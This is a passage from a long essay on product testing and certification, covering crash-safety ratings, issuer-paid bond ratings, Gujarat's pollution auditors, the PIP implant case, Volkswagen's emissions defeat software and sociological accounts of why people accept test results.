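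Carmakers did much less for pedestrians. Euro NCAP originally scored pedestrian protection separately, and the Commission reports that fewer than 7% of cars got three stars for it and only one car got four. The Commission expected little improvement until legislation came into force. Pedestrian protection benefits people other than the car's buyer, and a maker could advertise five stars for protecting occupants without mentioning the pedestrian score. In 2009 Euro NCAP merged the scores into one overall rating, so a car that protected pedestrians poorly could lose a star.

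Makers also advertised stars for versions of a car that had not earned them. According to the Independent's *NCAP stars lose their sparkle*, the cheapest Renault Modus lacked the curtain airbags of the car that Euro NCAP had tested, but six of the seven Renault dealers the newspaper asked said it was a five-star car too. Renault replied that this version made up only 1.2% of Modus sales. Euro NCAP now bases its main rating on equipment that is standard across Europe and gives a second rating to cars with an optional safety pack. The Cupra Raval, for example, got four stars in September 2026, or five with the pack.

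### Raising the requirements

Once nearly every car has the top score, the rating no longer helps buyers choose, and makers have little reason to improve further. IIHS reached this point with its first frontal test, in which 40% of the car's width hits the barrier. By 2016, most models had earned a good rating in that test for more than a decade. Euro NCAP was in a similar position in late 2025, when most cars in its last large batch of results under the old rules got five stars.

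The testers respond by adding harder tests or raising the scores a car needs for a given rating. Euro NCAP now revises its rules every three years and publishes them in advance, which gives engineers time to adapt. However, these changes make star ratings from different years hard to compare. Sellers of used cars have no incentive to tell buyers that a car rated five stars in 2010 might get far fewer today.

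### The side that IIHS did not test

IIHS introduced the small-overlap test in 2012. The following year, it rated 11 of 13 small SUVs marginal or poor. By 2016, 13 manufacturers had changed the structure of 97 vehicles in response, and nearly three quarters of those then earned a good rating, according to IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016).

IIHS ran the test only on the driver's side, because every car on the road has a driver and many have no passenger. In 2016 its engineers took seven small SUVs with good ratings and crashed them on the other side. These were the provisional ratings:

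| Vehicle | Driver's side | Passenger's side |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 Hyundai Tucson | Good | Good |
| 2015 Buick Encore | Good | Acceptable |
| 2015 Honda CR-V | Good | Acceptable |
| 2015 Mazda CX-5 | Good | Acceptable |
| 2014 Nissan Rogue | Good | Marginal |
| 2014 Subaru Forester | Good | Marginal |
| 2015 Toyota RAV4 | Good | Poor |

The barrier pushed the RAV4's structure 13 inches further into the cabin on the passenger's side than on the driver's, and the RAV4's door came open. In the Rogue the difference was 10 inches, and the pillar that holds the door hinges tore off. With the bumper covers off, the engineers could see that both vehicles had extra structure on only one side. The Forester and CX-5 looked symmetrical but also did much worse on the passenger's side, probably because their makers had used stronger or thicker metal around the driver.

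Some of the gaps had causes other than carmakers designing for the test. IIHS thought the small differences in the Tucson and CR-V could be normal variation between tests, and the parts that hold the steering wheel and pedals brace the driver's side of any car. The large gaps are hard to explain this way because of a second experiment, in which the engineers ran the older 40% test on the passenger's side of a CR-V and a RAV4, and both did well. Many models sell worldwide, and in countries that drive on the left, testers run that older test on the American passenger's side. Only IIHS ran the small-overlap test, and no one was running it on the passenger's side.

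Whether this was gaming the test is debatable, because drivers were safer. David Zuby, the institute's chief research officer, said that IIHS had encouraged makers to start with the driver's side if that let them improve more vehicles quickly. The makers also didn't deceive anybody, as Volkswagen did about its diesel emissions. But a family that chose a RAV4 for its good rating would have been wrong to assume that the rating covered both front seats, and more than 1,600 front-seat passengers died in frontal crashes in the United States in 2014.

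IIHS published its first passenger-side ratings in October 2017 and made them a condition of its highest award for 2018 models. None of the midsize cars in the first group had a structure rated poor or marginal, according to The Truth About Cars' *IIHS Throws Another Hurdle at Automakers* (2017). The 2016 results were for SUVs, so the two groups aren't directly comparable, but the makers of the midsize cars had known for more than a year that the ratings were likely. Toyota did not reinforce the passenger's side of the RAV4 until it replaced the model for 2019.

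IIHS then found a similar gap in back-seat protection. In 2022 it added a rear passenger dummy to its older 40% overlap test, which nearly every model had been passing for years, and only two of 15 small SUVs got a good rating. Manufacturers had spent those years improving belts and airbags for the front seats.

### Do the ratings predict deaths and injuries?

Counting deaths per car sold, the simplest check on the ratings, could be very misleading. If cautious drivers prefer five-star cars and crash half as often as other people, those cars will have half as many deaths per car even if they protect people no better than other cars do.

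Researchers can avoid much of this problem by comparing two cars in the same crash. Charles Kahane of NHTSA did this in 1994 for head-on collisions in which both drivers wore seat belts, adjusting for the cars' weights and the drivers' age and sex. The driver of a car with a good NCAP score was 20 to 25% less likely to die than the driver of an equally heavy car with a poor one.

Anders Lie and Claes Tingvall used a similar method on Swedish police records of collisions between two cars. They divided the number of crashes that injured the driver of the higher-rated car by the number that injured the other driver. If 100 crashes injure both drivers, 180 injure only the driver of the higher-rated car and 300 injure only the other driver, the ratio is 280 to 400, or 0.7, so the driver of the higher-rated car has a 30% lower risk of injury. They found roughly that reduction in serious and fatal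 injuries for cars with three or four stars, compared with cars that had two stars or no rating. They found no such difference for minor injuries.

A larger Swedish study in 2010, by Anders Kullgren, Lie and Tingvall, compared five-star cars with two-star cars. In the five-star cars, the risk of any injury was 10% lower, of serious or fatal injury 23% lower, and of death 68% lower. Deaths were few, so the last figure has a margin of error of 32 points either way. In the United States, Eric Teoh and Adrian Lund of IIHS found in 2011 that when another vehicle hit the driver's side, drivers of cars with a good side-impact rating were 70% less likely to die than drivers of cars with a poor one. This figure is adjusted for differences between the drivers and vehicles.

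Comparing cars in the same crash controls for how often people crash, but not for how likely they are to survive a crash. Drivers of five-star cars may be younger or more likely to wear a belt, and police records of belt use are unreliable. Five-star cars also tend to be newer, and may have improved in ways that the tests do not measure. Much of this research came from NHTSA, IIHS and the Swedish road authority, all of which had a stake in the programmes they were checking. Still, the results are consistent across two countries and across frontal and side crashes, and the effects are largest for the severe injuries that the tests focus on. Higher-rated cars very probably protect people better, though the percentages are less certain.

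Some other popular figures are weaker evidence. The European Commission cites a fall of about one third in the chance of a life-threatening injury in cars that NCAP tested, but this fall was measured in the crash tests themselves and would also appear if makers had only learned to do well in them. The AA says Euro NCAP has helped save more than 78,000 lives, but an estimate like that depends on guessing how safe cars would have become without the programme, when laws, roads and seat-belt use were changing too.

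### Do buyers use them?

In a 1999 survey, 78% of Americans who had recently bought or leased a vehicle said safety had been important in their decision. But when General Motors asked customers in 1994 why they had chosen their vehicle over their second choice, safety came sixth of 38 reasons. Both figures appear in the Transportation Research Board's *An Assessment of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's Rating System* (2002). The report's committee looked for data on how ratings affected purchases but could not obtain any. NHTSA itself had not surveyed buyers about this.

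In discussion groups that NHTSA commissioned on its rollover ratings, more than 10% of participants still thought that a vehicle with fewer stars was safer after reading an explanation. Buyers got more of their safety information from car salespeople (37%) than from Consumer Reports (29%).

An awful result can ruin a car's sales, as it did the Rover 100's, but there is little evidence that many buyers choose a car because it has five stars rather than four. Makers have redesigned their cars for the ratings anyway. By 2001, IIHS had tested 32 updated designs, and 20 were rated higher than the models they replaced. Makers may have overestimated how much buyers cared, or wanted the stars for their advertisements. Large customers also gave them a more definite reason. In 2011, for example, the Australian government began requiring five stars for most passenger cars in its own fleet, so makers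 without them lost those orders.

### The 2026 rules and the return of the button

Euro NCAP introduced its largest revision since 2009 this year. It now scores each car out of 100 in four "stages" and decides the stars mainly by the worst of them, so that a strong body cannot make up for bad brakes. Euro NCAP's *Overall Assessment Protocol* (2026) phases in the scores that a car needs for five stars:

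| Stage | 2026 | 2027 | From 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe driving | 60 | 70 | 80 |
| Crash avoidance | 70 | 80 | 80 |
| Crash protection | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Post-crash safety | 80 | 80 | 80 |

If a car falls up to five points short in one of the first three stages, a surplus from the stage next to it can make up the difference. The Nissan Leaf scored only 58 for crash avoidance in November 2026, two points below the minimum for four stars, but got four stars because it had surplus points elsewhere. The other nine cars in that round got five stars, according to ecomento's *Euro NCAP* (2026), and the Mercedes-Benz GLE already met the requirements for 2027.

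The revision was partly meant to make the tests harder to game. In Auto Express' *Euro NCAP car crash safety ratings get major four-pronged shake-up*, Adriano Palao, who manages Euro NCAP's tests of driver-assistance systems, said his team had tried moving a test car slightly to one side or parking another vehicle near the target. These changes had a "tremendous effect" on how some systems performed, and the team concluded that manufacturers had tuned those systems for the test and not the road. Euro NCAP now reserves the right to vary its scenarios, but it still relies on manufacturers' own evidence in places. The 25 points for driver-monitoring systems depend on a dossier from the manufacturer, which a laboratory spot-checks.

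The revision also covers touchscreens. Carmakers had been moving controls from buttons to screens, which are cheaper and look modern but require drivers to look at them. Under Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026), a car earns the points for its indicators, gear selector, hazard lights, horn and emergency-call button only if every one of them has a physical control that the driver can find by touch. Similar rules apply to wipers and main-beam headlights.

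Many people expected these rules to be decisive. Chan (2024), in *Euro NCAP to require selected physical controls for five-star rating from 2026*, reported that no car could get five stars without the buttons, and other outlets repeated it. The results have been quite different. The scores for driving controls come from ecomento's *Euro-NCAP-Crashtest* (2026) and the rest from Euro NCAP:

| Car | Driving controls | Safe driving | Stars |
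|---|---|---|---|
| BMW iX3 | 100% | 73 | 5 |
| Geely E2 | 80% | 79 | 5 |
| Zeekr 7GT | 20% | 79 | 5 |
| Aion UT | 20% | 66 | 5 |
| Leapmotor B05 | 0% | 66 | 5 |

The Leapmotor scored nothing for its driving controls and still got five stars, because those controls are worth only 2.5 of the 100 points for safe driving. The higher thresholds may not make the controls matter much more. The Zeekr's 79 would be one point short in 2028, but its surplus in crash avoidance would cover the difference, so it would not need more buttons. The Leapmotor would miss five stars in 2027, and adding buttons would not earn it enough points to change that.

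Within the crash-protection stage, good results for occupants can still make up for poor protection of pedestrians, as they did for the iX3. It scored 64% for protecting pedestrians and cyclists, and just 17% for protecting their pelvises, according to Autotouring, a Luxembourg motoring magazine.

Some makers have brought buttons back. Business Motoring's *Audi, Kia commended by Euro NCAP for physical buttons* reports that, according to Euro NCAP, Audi did so after hearing customers' complaints and Euro NCAP's own criticism of earlier models. The new Audi Q7 scored 90% for driving controls. In 2025, Volkswagen's design chief, Andreas Mindt, called the loss of buttons a mistake and promised to restore the most important ones on every model. BGR's *Some New Cars Are Finally Adding Buttons Again* attributes such reversals largely to drivers who disliked the screens. Because Euro NCAP and these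 drivers both wanted buttons, it is hard to separate their effects. It is also early to judge the effect of the ratings, because makers had settled the interiors of many 2026 cars before Euro NCAP published its plans.

The European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group, welcomed the new rules but insisted in its *Euro NCAP* that voluntary ratings are no substitute for legislation. China may soon allow a comparison between the two. Electrek (2026) reported in July that the Chinese government had finalised a rule requiring physical controls for 19 functions from July 2027, although Internet Info Agency's *MIIT Proposes Mandatory Physical Buttons for 19 Driving Functions, Effective July 2027* (2026) still described it as a draft in August. If the rule takes effect, Zeekr, Aion and Leapmotor will have to fit buttons in their largest market, whether or not they seek Euro NCAP's 2.5 points.

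## What happens when the tested firm pays, 1970 to 2021

Carmakers don't hire the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, so they cannot replace it with a more lenient tester. In most commercial testing, the manufacturer pays the tester and can look for a lenient one. The usual defence of this arrangement is that a tester depends on its reputation, because if it passes bad products and people find out, its certificates become worthless and it loses all its clients.

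Whether honesty pays depends on how much profit the tester would lose by failing a product, how much it would lose if caught passing an unsafe one, and how likely it is to be caught. Suppose a tester has 100 clients and makes a profit of $2,000 a year on each. One client's product is unsafe, and the client will leave if the tester fails it. Failing the product would therefore lose the tester $2,000 a year. If it passes the product and is exposed, it could lose all its clients and the whole $200,000. Honesty then pays as long as the chance of exposure is above 1 in 100. If that client supplies a fifth of the tester's profit, the chance has to be above 1 in 5. Leniency also becomes more tempting if exposure would drive away only some of the clients, or would come only after many years. Underwriters Laboratories was in a strong position in the 1930s because it could easily afford to lose a client.

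The reputation argument also assumes that clients want a strict tester. They do if buyers or gatekeepers ignore weak certificates. But if a firm only needs a document to file with an official who will not check it, a reputation for leniency attracts business.

### How little a certifier may reveal

An honest tester may still publish very little. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, modelled a certifier that has no competitors and decides in advance how much of its findings to publish. In a range of settings, it profits most by revealing only whether a product meets some minimal standard.

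For example, suppose products cost nothing to make and their values to buyers are spread evenly from $0 to $10. The certifier charges just under $5 and certifies everything. Buyers assume that a product without a certificate is worthless, so every maker pays, and buyers offer $5, the average value, for a certified product. The certifier takes nearly all the money and buyers learn nothing. If the certifier published each product's exact value instead, its best fee would be $5, and only the makers of the better half of products would pay it, even if buyers still treated uncertified products as worthless. Its income would fall from almost $5 to $2.50 per maker in the market. If some products were harmful, the certifier would gain by refusing to certify those, but not by refusing any others.

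This result depends on quality being fixed and on buyers assuming the worst about uncertified products, which real buyers often don't do. *Opacity and honest certification* (2013) points out that nobody would bribe a certifier that reveals almost nothing, but that makers who can choose their quality have no reason to improve it unless some information reaches buyers. Albano and Lizzeri (2001), in *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality*, found that a certifier does raise quality when makers can choose it, though not as much as fully informed buyers would.

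Real pass/fail marks look rather like those in Lizzeri's model. According to *Coarse Grades*, a later economic analysis, certifiers such as Underwriters Laboratories typically keep the exact test results secret. This secrecy, like silence about failed products, may simply make manufacturers more willing to apply. Lizzeri also showed that competition between certifiers can lead them to reveal everything, but it can have the opposite effect when the tested firms choose the certifier.

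### Bond ratings before and after issuers paid

A bond rating is a letter grade for the risk that a borrower will not repay. John Moody began publishing ratings in 1909, and for decades investors paid for them by buying rating manuals. In October 1970 his firm, Moody's, announced that it would charge companies for rating their bonds. Its main rival, Standard and Poor's (S&P), did the same in July 1974.

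For nearly four years, Moody's charged bond issuers for ratings and S&P did not, though both rated many of the same bonds. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared the two agencies' ratings of corporate bonds issued from 1971 to 1978. Before S&P began charging issuers, Moody's rated the same bond higher on average. Afterwards, S&P's ratings rose until the difference disappeared. Bonds becoming safer can't explain this, because Moody's ratings would have risen too.

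The average rise was about a fifth of a rating category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a full category. It cut the issuer's interest rate by about a tenth of a percentage point, or $51,000 a year in 1974. Jiang and colleagues found a rise only in bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better grade. This suggests that payment influenced the ratings, and it is harder to explain if S&P had just been too harsh before or issuers had started to give it better information.

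In *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?*, Mählmann (2011) found that firms with longer ties to a rating agency had better ratings than similar firms but did not default less often. Investors partly allowed for this by demanding a discount on those firms' bonds.

Regulation weakened the reputational pressure that should have limited this inflation. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began using ratings from "nationally recognized" agencies to set how much capital securities dealers must hold against the bonds they held. Smith and Wright (2021), in *Sowing the Seeds of a Future Crisis*, found from the SEC's archives that officials had argued vigorously over whether to rely on agencies paid by issuers. Other regulators later copied the rule, so investors often needed a rating whether or not they believed it. The agencies gave investment-grade ratings to many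 of the mortgage securities that collapsed in the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, yet more than a decade later the three largest agencies still had about 85% of the market.

Making investors pay again would not fully solve the problem. *Information Acquisition and Rating Agencies* (Cole and Cooley, 2023) shows that investor-paid rating is efficient only if the agency can stop investors from using its ratings for free. Otherwise there is too little rating. Issuers' fees also paid for more work. According to a history cited by Smith and Wright, the leading agencies had only a "handful" of analysts before the change, but by 1995 Moody's had 560 and S&P had 800.

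Buyers may also want a generous rating. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones, a rating agency that investors pay, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Investors whose regulators limit them to well-rated bonds can earn more if a risky bond has a good rating. Having buyers pay therefore removes the bias only when they want accurate ratings.

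### Gujarat's auditors

The best evidence on testing paid for by the tested firm comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to change how auditors got work and how they were paid (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

From 1996, the most polluting plants in Gujarat had to submit a yearly audit by a private firm that they chose and paid. The auditor was supposed to visit three times a year and measure pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases. The scheme already had safeguards. Auditors needed technical qualifications and a new licence every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for a false report.

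Nobody involved trusted the results. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average for an audit, but taking the measurements at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were evidently not taking them.

The experiment covered all 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat that were eligible for these audits, most of them textile factories. The researchers chose 233 at random for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

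- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the auditor's pay depended on accuracy. The half whose readings were closest to the re-checks got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

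Late in the second year, the engineers also re-checked a sample of plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit for soot and dust from boilers, 150 milligrams per cubic metre, but the engineers found that 59% exceeded it. Of the auditors' readings, 73% fell between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself. Across all pollutants, the old system's auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limits.

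The new system cut these false reports by about 80%, but auditors still reported suspiciously many readings just under the soot limit. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly at the plants the researchers had assigned to them, so the improvement did not come from picking more honest firms.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less than the others, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. For one common measure of organic waste in water, that would be a difference of roughly 43 milligrams per litre. The legal limit was 30, and the average plant discharged 191. Nearly all the improvement was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limits hardly changed.

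This pattern fits how the regulator punished plants. It threatened closure or cut off power in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where the reading was less than 1.5 times the limit. An honest report was therefore dangerous mainly for the worst polluters. The size of the fall in pollution is less certain than the change in reporting, because a few very dirty plants under the old system account for part of it. Capping the highest 1% of readings shrank the fall to 0.11 standard deviations.

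Which part of the package worked is less clear, because every plant under the new system got all of it, and Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test the parts separately. They had reasons to expect the parts to depend on each other. Without re-checks, auditors could have taken the higher pay without reporting more accurately. Re-checks without assignment would have left auditors competing for business from plants that wanted a lenient report.

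Some evidence suggests that accuracy pay helped on its own. Reported pollution under the new system fell during the first year, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when accuracy pay began, with no similar jump under the old system. The timing suggests that accuracy pay caused the jump, but the researchers introduced it everywhere at once, so something else could have been the cause. The evidence that re-checks helped on their own is weaker. Auditors who had recently had a reading re-checked became more accurate at plants under the old system, where they had not expected re-checks.

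The experiment lasted only two years, and over a longer period auditors might have learned to collude with the engineers who checked them. The researchers tentatively put the cost at $1,300 per plant and the benefit of cleaner air and water at $7,300.

### The implants that nobody tested

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made silicone breast implants. To sell them in Europe, it needed approval from a "notified body", a certifier that a government has authorised to apply European safety rules. PIP hired one, the German firm TÜV Rheinland.

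In 1997, TÜV Rheinland approved PIP's quality system, which covered its procedures for designing, making and inspecting implants. It renewed the approval three times. In March 2004, after implants had moved into Europe's highest risk class for medical devices, TÜV Rheinland also certified the design, using a dossier supplied by PIP that named a medical gel from the American company Nusil.

From October 2002, PIP filled many of its implants with an unapproved gel. Health inspectors discovered this in March 2010, and the French health ministry advised women to have the implants removed because they might rupture early and the gel could cause inflammation. TÜV Rheinland had inspected PIP 13 times between 1997 and 2010 without finding any cause for concern, according to NDTV's *German Safety Firm Held Liable Over French Breast Implant Scandal*. A Toulon commercial court found that TÜV Rheinland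 announced its visits in advance and never took an implant from the production line for analysis during that period. TÜV Rheinland's lawyers quoted these findings in the appeal recorded in *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a judgment of the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court.

The fraud was visible in PIP's accounts. In 2004 PIP made about 20,000 implants, as many as in the previous three years, but bought none of the approved Nusil gel. It deleted its purchases of the unapproved gel from its computer records, but it did not invent purchases of Nusil to replace them. TÜV Rheinland's auditors checked the purchasing department that November and noticed nothing. PIP's employees hid the unapproved gel only when they knew an audit was coming, so an unannounced visit would very likely have exposed it.

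TÜV Rheinland's defence, in TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023), is that the law asked it to verify PIP's procedures, not to test finished products, and that PIP deceived it. The criminal courts did treat it as a victim of PIP's fraud. The civil courts disagreed with one another for years, in cases brought by different groups of women and distributors:

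| Year | Court | Ruling on TÜV Rheinland |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Toulon commercial court | Liable |
| 2015 | Aix-en-Provence appeal court | Not liable |
| 2018 | Cour de cassation | Overturned the 2015 ruling |
| 2021 | Versailles appeal court | Not liable |
| February 2021 | Aix-en-Provence appeal court | Liable |
| May 2021 | Paris appeal court | Liable, but only from September 2006 |

Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015) reported that hundreds of women would have to repay their damages after the 2015 ruling. The February 2021 ruling accepted the claims of 13,456 women and rejected those of 6,205 others who could not show that they had the certified model, according to the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence's *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021). It awarded €3,000 to each successful plaintiff (DW's *PIP breast implants*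 (2021)).

In 2017 the European Union's top court held that a notified body has no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or read a maker's business records, but must do whatever is necessary once there are signs that a device may break the rules. Much of the later disagreement was over what counted as a sign and when TÜV Rheinland should have seen it, which the French judges had to decide. The Aix judges thought the missing gel was obvious in November 2004. In 2023 the Cour de cassation upheld their finding of fault but sent the question of damages to another court, because the Aix judges had held TÜV Rheinland responsible for implants made before the fraud began.

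No court found that TÜV Rheinland had been lenient with PIP to keep its fees, so the case is weak evidence that payment by manufacturers corrupts testers. It better shows how little checking the fee covered. A woman who learned that a German safety firm had certified her implants would probably have assumed that someone had examined one. A certifier that offered to open implants and visit unannounced would have cost PIP more and put it at greater risk, and PIP was free to choose a cheaper one.

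### A road test that no carmaker ordered

Volkswagen's diesel fraud came to light because of a test that no carmaker had commissioned. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group funded largely by foundations, hired engineers at West Virginia University for well under $100,000 to measure how much pollution diesel cars produced on American roads.

The engineers put portable measuring equipment in three cars and drove them around California, taking one, a Volkswagen Passat, to Seattle and back. They reported in May 2014 that the Passat had emitted 5 to 20 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs, and a Volkswagen Jetta 15 to 35 times. The third car, a BMW, was generally within the limit. Both Volkswagens had passed the official test in a California state laboratory.

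In the official emissions test, the car runs on rollers and follows a fixed schedule of speeds. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency, Volkswagen's software detected the test from the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. A car on rollers can reach motorway speed without anyone turning the wheel, which almost never happens on a road. Moritz Contag and other computer scientists later examined the code and found that it also compared the distance the car had covered with the schedules of known tests. If the readings matched a test, the software kept the pollution controls fully on. Otherwise it turned them down, which in some models saved the fluid that cleans the exhaust.

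After the university found the discrepancy, Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled the cars, but California's regulators tested them again and found that they were still too dirty. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, only after the regulators threatened to withhold approval from its 2016 diesel models. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

California's laboratory took no money from Volkswagen and measured the cars honestly, but it still missed the fraud because the cars' software could recognize the test. Independence helped indirectly, by leaving the engineers free to run a test that no carmaker would have ordered.

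### Which safeguards have evidence behind them

The Gujarat package has the strongest support, because a randomised experiment showed that it made the reports more accurate and reduced the pollution they measured. The experiment tested the package as a whole, so a scheme that copied only the random assignment or only the central fund might work, but nobody has shown that it would. Such a scheme would also need someone to act on bad results, as the regulator did in Gujarat when plants were far over the limit.

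Before the experiment, Gujarat already used two popular remedies, licensing auditors and making them rotate between clients, but nearly a third of readings were still false. The state also had dozens of competing audit firms. Competition did not lead to full disclosure, as it does in Lizzeri's model, because the plants chose their auditors and many plants wanted a cheap, favourable report.

S&P's ratings are good evidence that a tester is stricter when buyers pay it than when the tested firm does. But this evidence comes from one industry in the 1970s, and it does not show that stricter ratings predicted defaults better.

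Unannounced visits and tests of products taken from the production line are very plausible remedies for a fraud like PIP's, but the evidence for them is a single case and a court's view of what would have happened. Europe strengthened notified bodies' inspection powers in 2017, and Prescrire, a French medical journal, expected the change to take several years to have an effect. Tests that a manufacturer cannot predict have a better record, since they exposed Volkswagen's software and the weak passenger sides of some SUVs. These cases show that unpredictable tests can catch products built for the official test, but not how often they deter manufacturers from building such products.

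The threat of damages is the least certain. A tester that expects to pay for its mistakes has a reason to inspect more carefully, much as the fire insurers did. But PIP began using the unapproved gel in 2002, and French courts were still deciding TÜV Rheinland's share of the blame in 2021. A manager deciding how closely to inspect a client this year may not worry much about a judgment that could be two decades away.

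## How social scientists explain the power of testers, 1986 to 2025

Economists mostly explain a tester's influence by the information it gives to buyers. This explanation fits the Suzuki Samurai, whose sales collapsed after a bad rating, but it fits other cases less well. Underwriters Laboratories (UL) could keep an electric iron out of Los Angeles although few shoppers read its reports, and carmakers redesigned cars for ratings that may have swayed few buyers. Since the 1980s, sociologists and political scientists have looked for other explanations, and some of them began by asking why anyone accepts a test result.

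### From the test to the world

In a 1993 article on the sociology of testing, Trevor Pinch, a British sociologist of technology, argued that projecting from a test to actual use always depends on a judgement that the two situations are similar in the ways that matter. For example, someone who says "testing, one, two, three" into a microphone wants to know whether the audience will hear the speech, but the test shows only that the microphone worked a minute beforehand, in an emptier room.

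No two situations are exactly alike, so somebody has to decide which differences to ignore. Engineers usually agree on this, but an outsider can challenge their decision at any time. Pinch pointed out that people also test machines after a failure to work out what went wrong. In 1986 the physicist Richard Feynman dipped a piece of rubber seal in iced water to show why the space shuttle Challenger had failed on a cold morning. The glass of water had little in common with the rocket except temperature, but most people accepted that temperature was what mattered.

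Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist at the University of Edinburgh, studied a dispute over whether tests of US long-range missiles showed how accurate they would be in war. The Air Force estimated their accuracy by firing them from California at Kwajalein, an atoll in the Marshall Islands more than 4,000 miles away, but in a war they would have flown north over the Arctic. Critics argued that slightly different gravity along that route, or different weather over the targets, might push the warheads off course. They also doubted that a missile was still typical after technicians had shipped it to California and fitted it with instruments. The Air Force replied that it understood these effects well enough to correct for them, but nobody could settle the matter by experiment without firing missiles at the Soviet Union.

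Marres and Stark (2020), in *Put to the Test*, quote MacKenzie's conclusion that neither "logic" nor "reality" is enough to explain why people routinely accept test results as fact. MacKenzie argues that acceptance also depends on the shared habits of accredited experts. People with other loyalties may not share those habits. Barry Goldwater, who questioned missiles during the 1964 presidential campaign, was a general in the Air Force Reserve and favoured the manned bombers they were replacing, though that does not mean his doubts were wrong.

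MacKenzie also thought that confidence in a guidance system varies with distance from the work of building it. The engineers who build it know its weaknesses and are fairly cautious. Officials who rely on the engineers' figures are the most confident, and opponents of the programme are the least. MacKenzie called the dip in doubt among officials the "certainty trough". He sketched this pattern from interviews and did not measure it, but it would explain why a buyer may trust a certificate more than the laboratory engineer does.

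Jet engines are easier to study than missiles because birds do fly into them in service. *Epistemological Chicken* (Downer 2009) describes the bird-strike tests that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires of manufacturers. Engineers run a new engine at full power on a stand and fire a dead four-pound bird into it from a cannon (eight pounds for very large engines). The engine must shut down safely, without catching fire or throwing blades through its casing. It must also take in eight birds of a pound and a half in quick succession, and sixteen of three ounces, without losing more than a quarter of its power.

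The FAA has to use judgement even to decide whether an engine has passed. If two birds hit the same blade and the engine fails, the FAA may call the run unrepresentative and allow another. It may also refuse to count a pass if the birds missed the designated points. Engineers often use chickens, which are cheap, in place of gulls and ducks of the same weight. But when a cormorant badly damaged an American Airlines engine in 2004, the airline explained that cormorants are meatier and bonier than other birds. The test uses sixteen small birds to represent a flock, but one airliner left 430 dead starlings on a runway in Dallas. The test did not include volleys of large birds, although geese fly in flocks.

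The most technical dispute was over the birds' speed. According to Downer, the cannon fired them at 200 knots, roughly the speed of an aircraft taking off or landing, while critics noted that aircraft may fly at 250 knots below 10,000 feet. The FAA answered that faster birds would put less stress on the blades, which the pilots' association called an unproven assumption. Downer concluded that both sides relied on assumptions that nobody could test.

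That was a little too pessimistic. In January 2009 Canada geese disabled both engines of US Airways Flight 1549, which came down on the Hudson River. Investigators found that the geese had wrecked the engines' cores. They also found that full take-off power is not the hardest condition for a core, because a fast fan slices up a bird and throws much of it outwards. In 2023 the FAA added a test in which a faster bird hits an engine whose fan is turning more slowly, as it would in a climb. The FAA may have been right about the blades and the pilots right to worry about speed, but it took an accident to show which difference mattered.

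A test can also become a worse guide if conditions change after it is written. AINonline's *Bird-ingestion Test Requirements Amended* (2007) reports that the FAA tightened its rules for large engines partly because bird patterns near airports had changed. By then, manufacturers had largely adopted the stricter standard.

Airliners are surprisingly safe, given how uncertain the tests are. Downer (2024), in *Rational Accidents*, argues that no test or calculation could establish such reliability in advance. Manufacturers achieve it by changing their designs slowly and learning from an enormous number of flights, including those that crash. Downer does not think nuclear engineers can be as confident in their calculations, because the method depends heavily on conditions in aviation. There are far fewer reactors than airliners, and reactor accidents are too dangerous to rely on for lessons.

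For Pinch, MacKenzie and Downer, a test result influences only people who accept that the test resembles real use. This explains many disputes between testers and manufacturers. Suzuki attacked the magazine's steering course, and buyers of small SUVs trusted a small-overlap rating for a side of the car that nobody had crash-tested. It explains less well why a manufacturer that thinks a test is nonsense changes its product anyway.

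### A step that others cannot skip

The French sociologist Michel Callon offered an explanation that does not require people to agree about the test. *Some elements of a sociology of translation* (Callon, 1986) follows three marine researchers who came back from Japan with a way of raising scallops. Growers there let the larvae attach to collectors hung in the sea, where predators could not reach them. In St Brieuc Bay, in Brittany, scallop stocks were falling, and fishermen's representatives had begun to worry.

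The researchers argued that everyone's hopes depended on whether French scallop larvae would also anchor themselves. Fishermen needed the answer to protect their future income, and other scientists needed it because they knew almost nothing about young scallops. Callon also counts the scallops as a party, since they needed shelter to survive. If the others accepted this argument, they would have to go through the researchers' programme to get what they wanted. Callon calls such a position an obligatory passage point.

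Callon divides the work of creating one into four overlapping "moments". In problematisation, the researchers define other people's problems so that the research becomes the solution. In interessement, they weaken the ties between those people and anyone who might draw them away. In enrolment, the parties bargain until each accepts a role. In mobilisation, a few representatives come to stand for many. In Callon's case, a few larvae on a collector stood for all the scallops in the bay, and a few delegates stood for all the fishermen.

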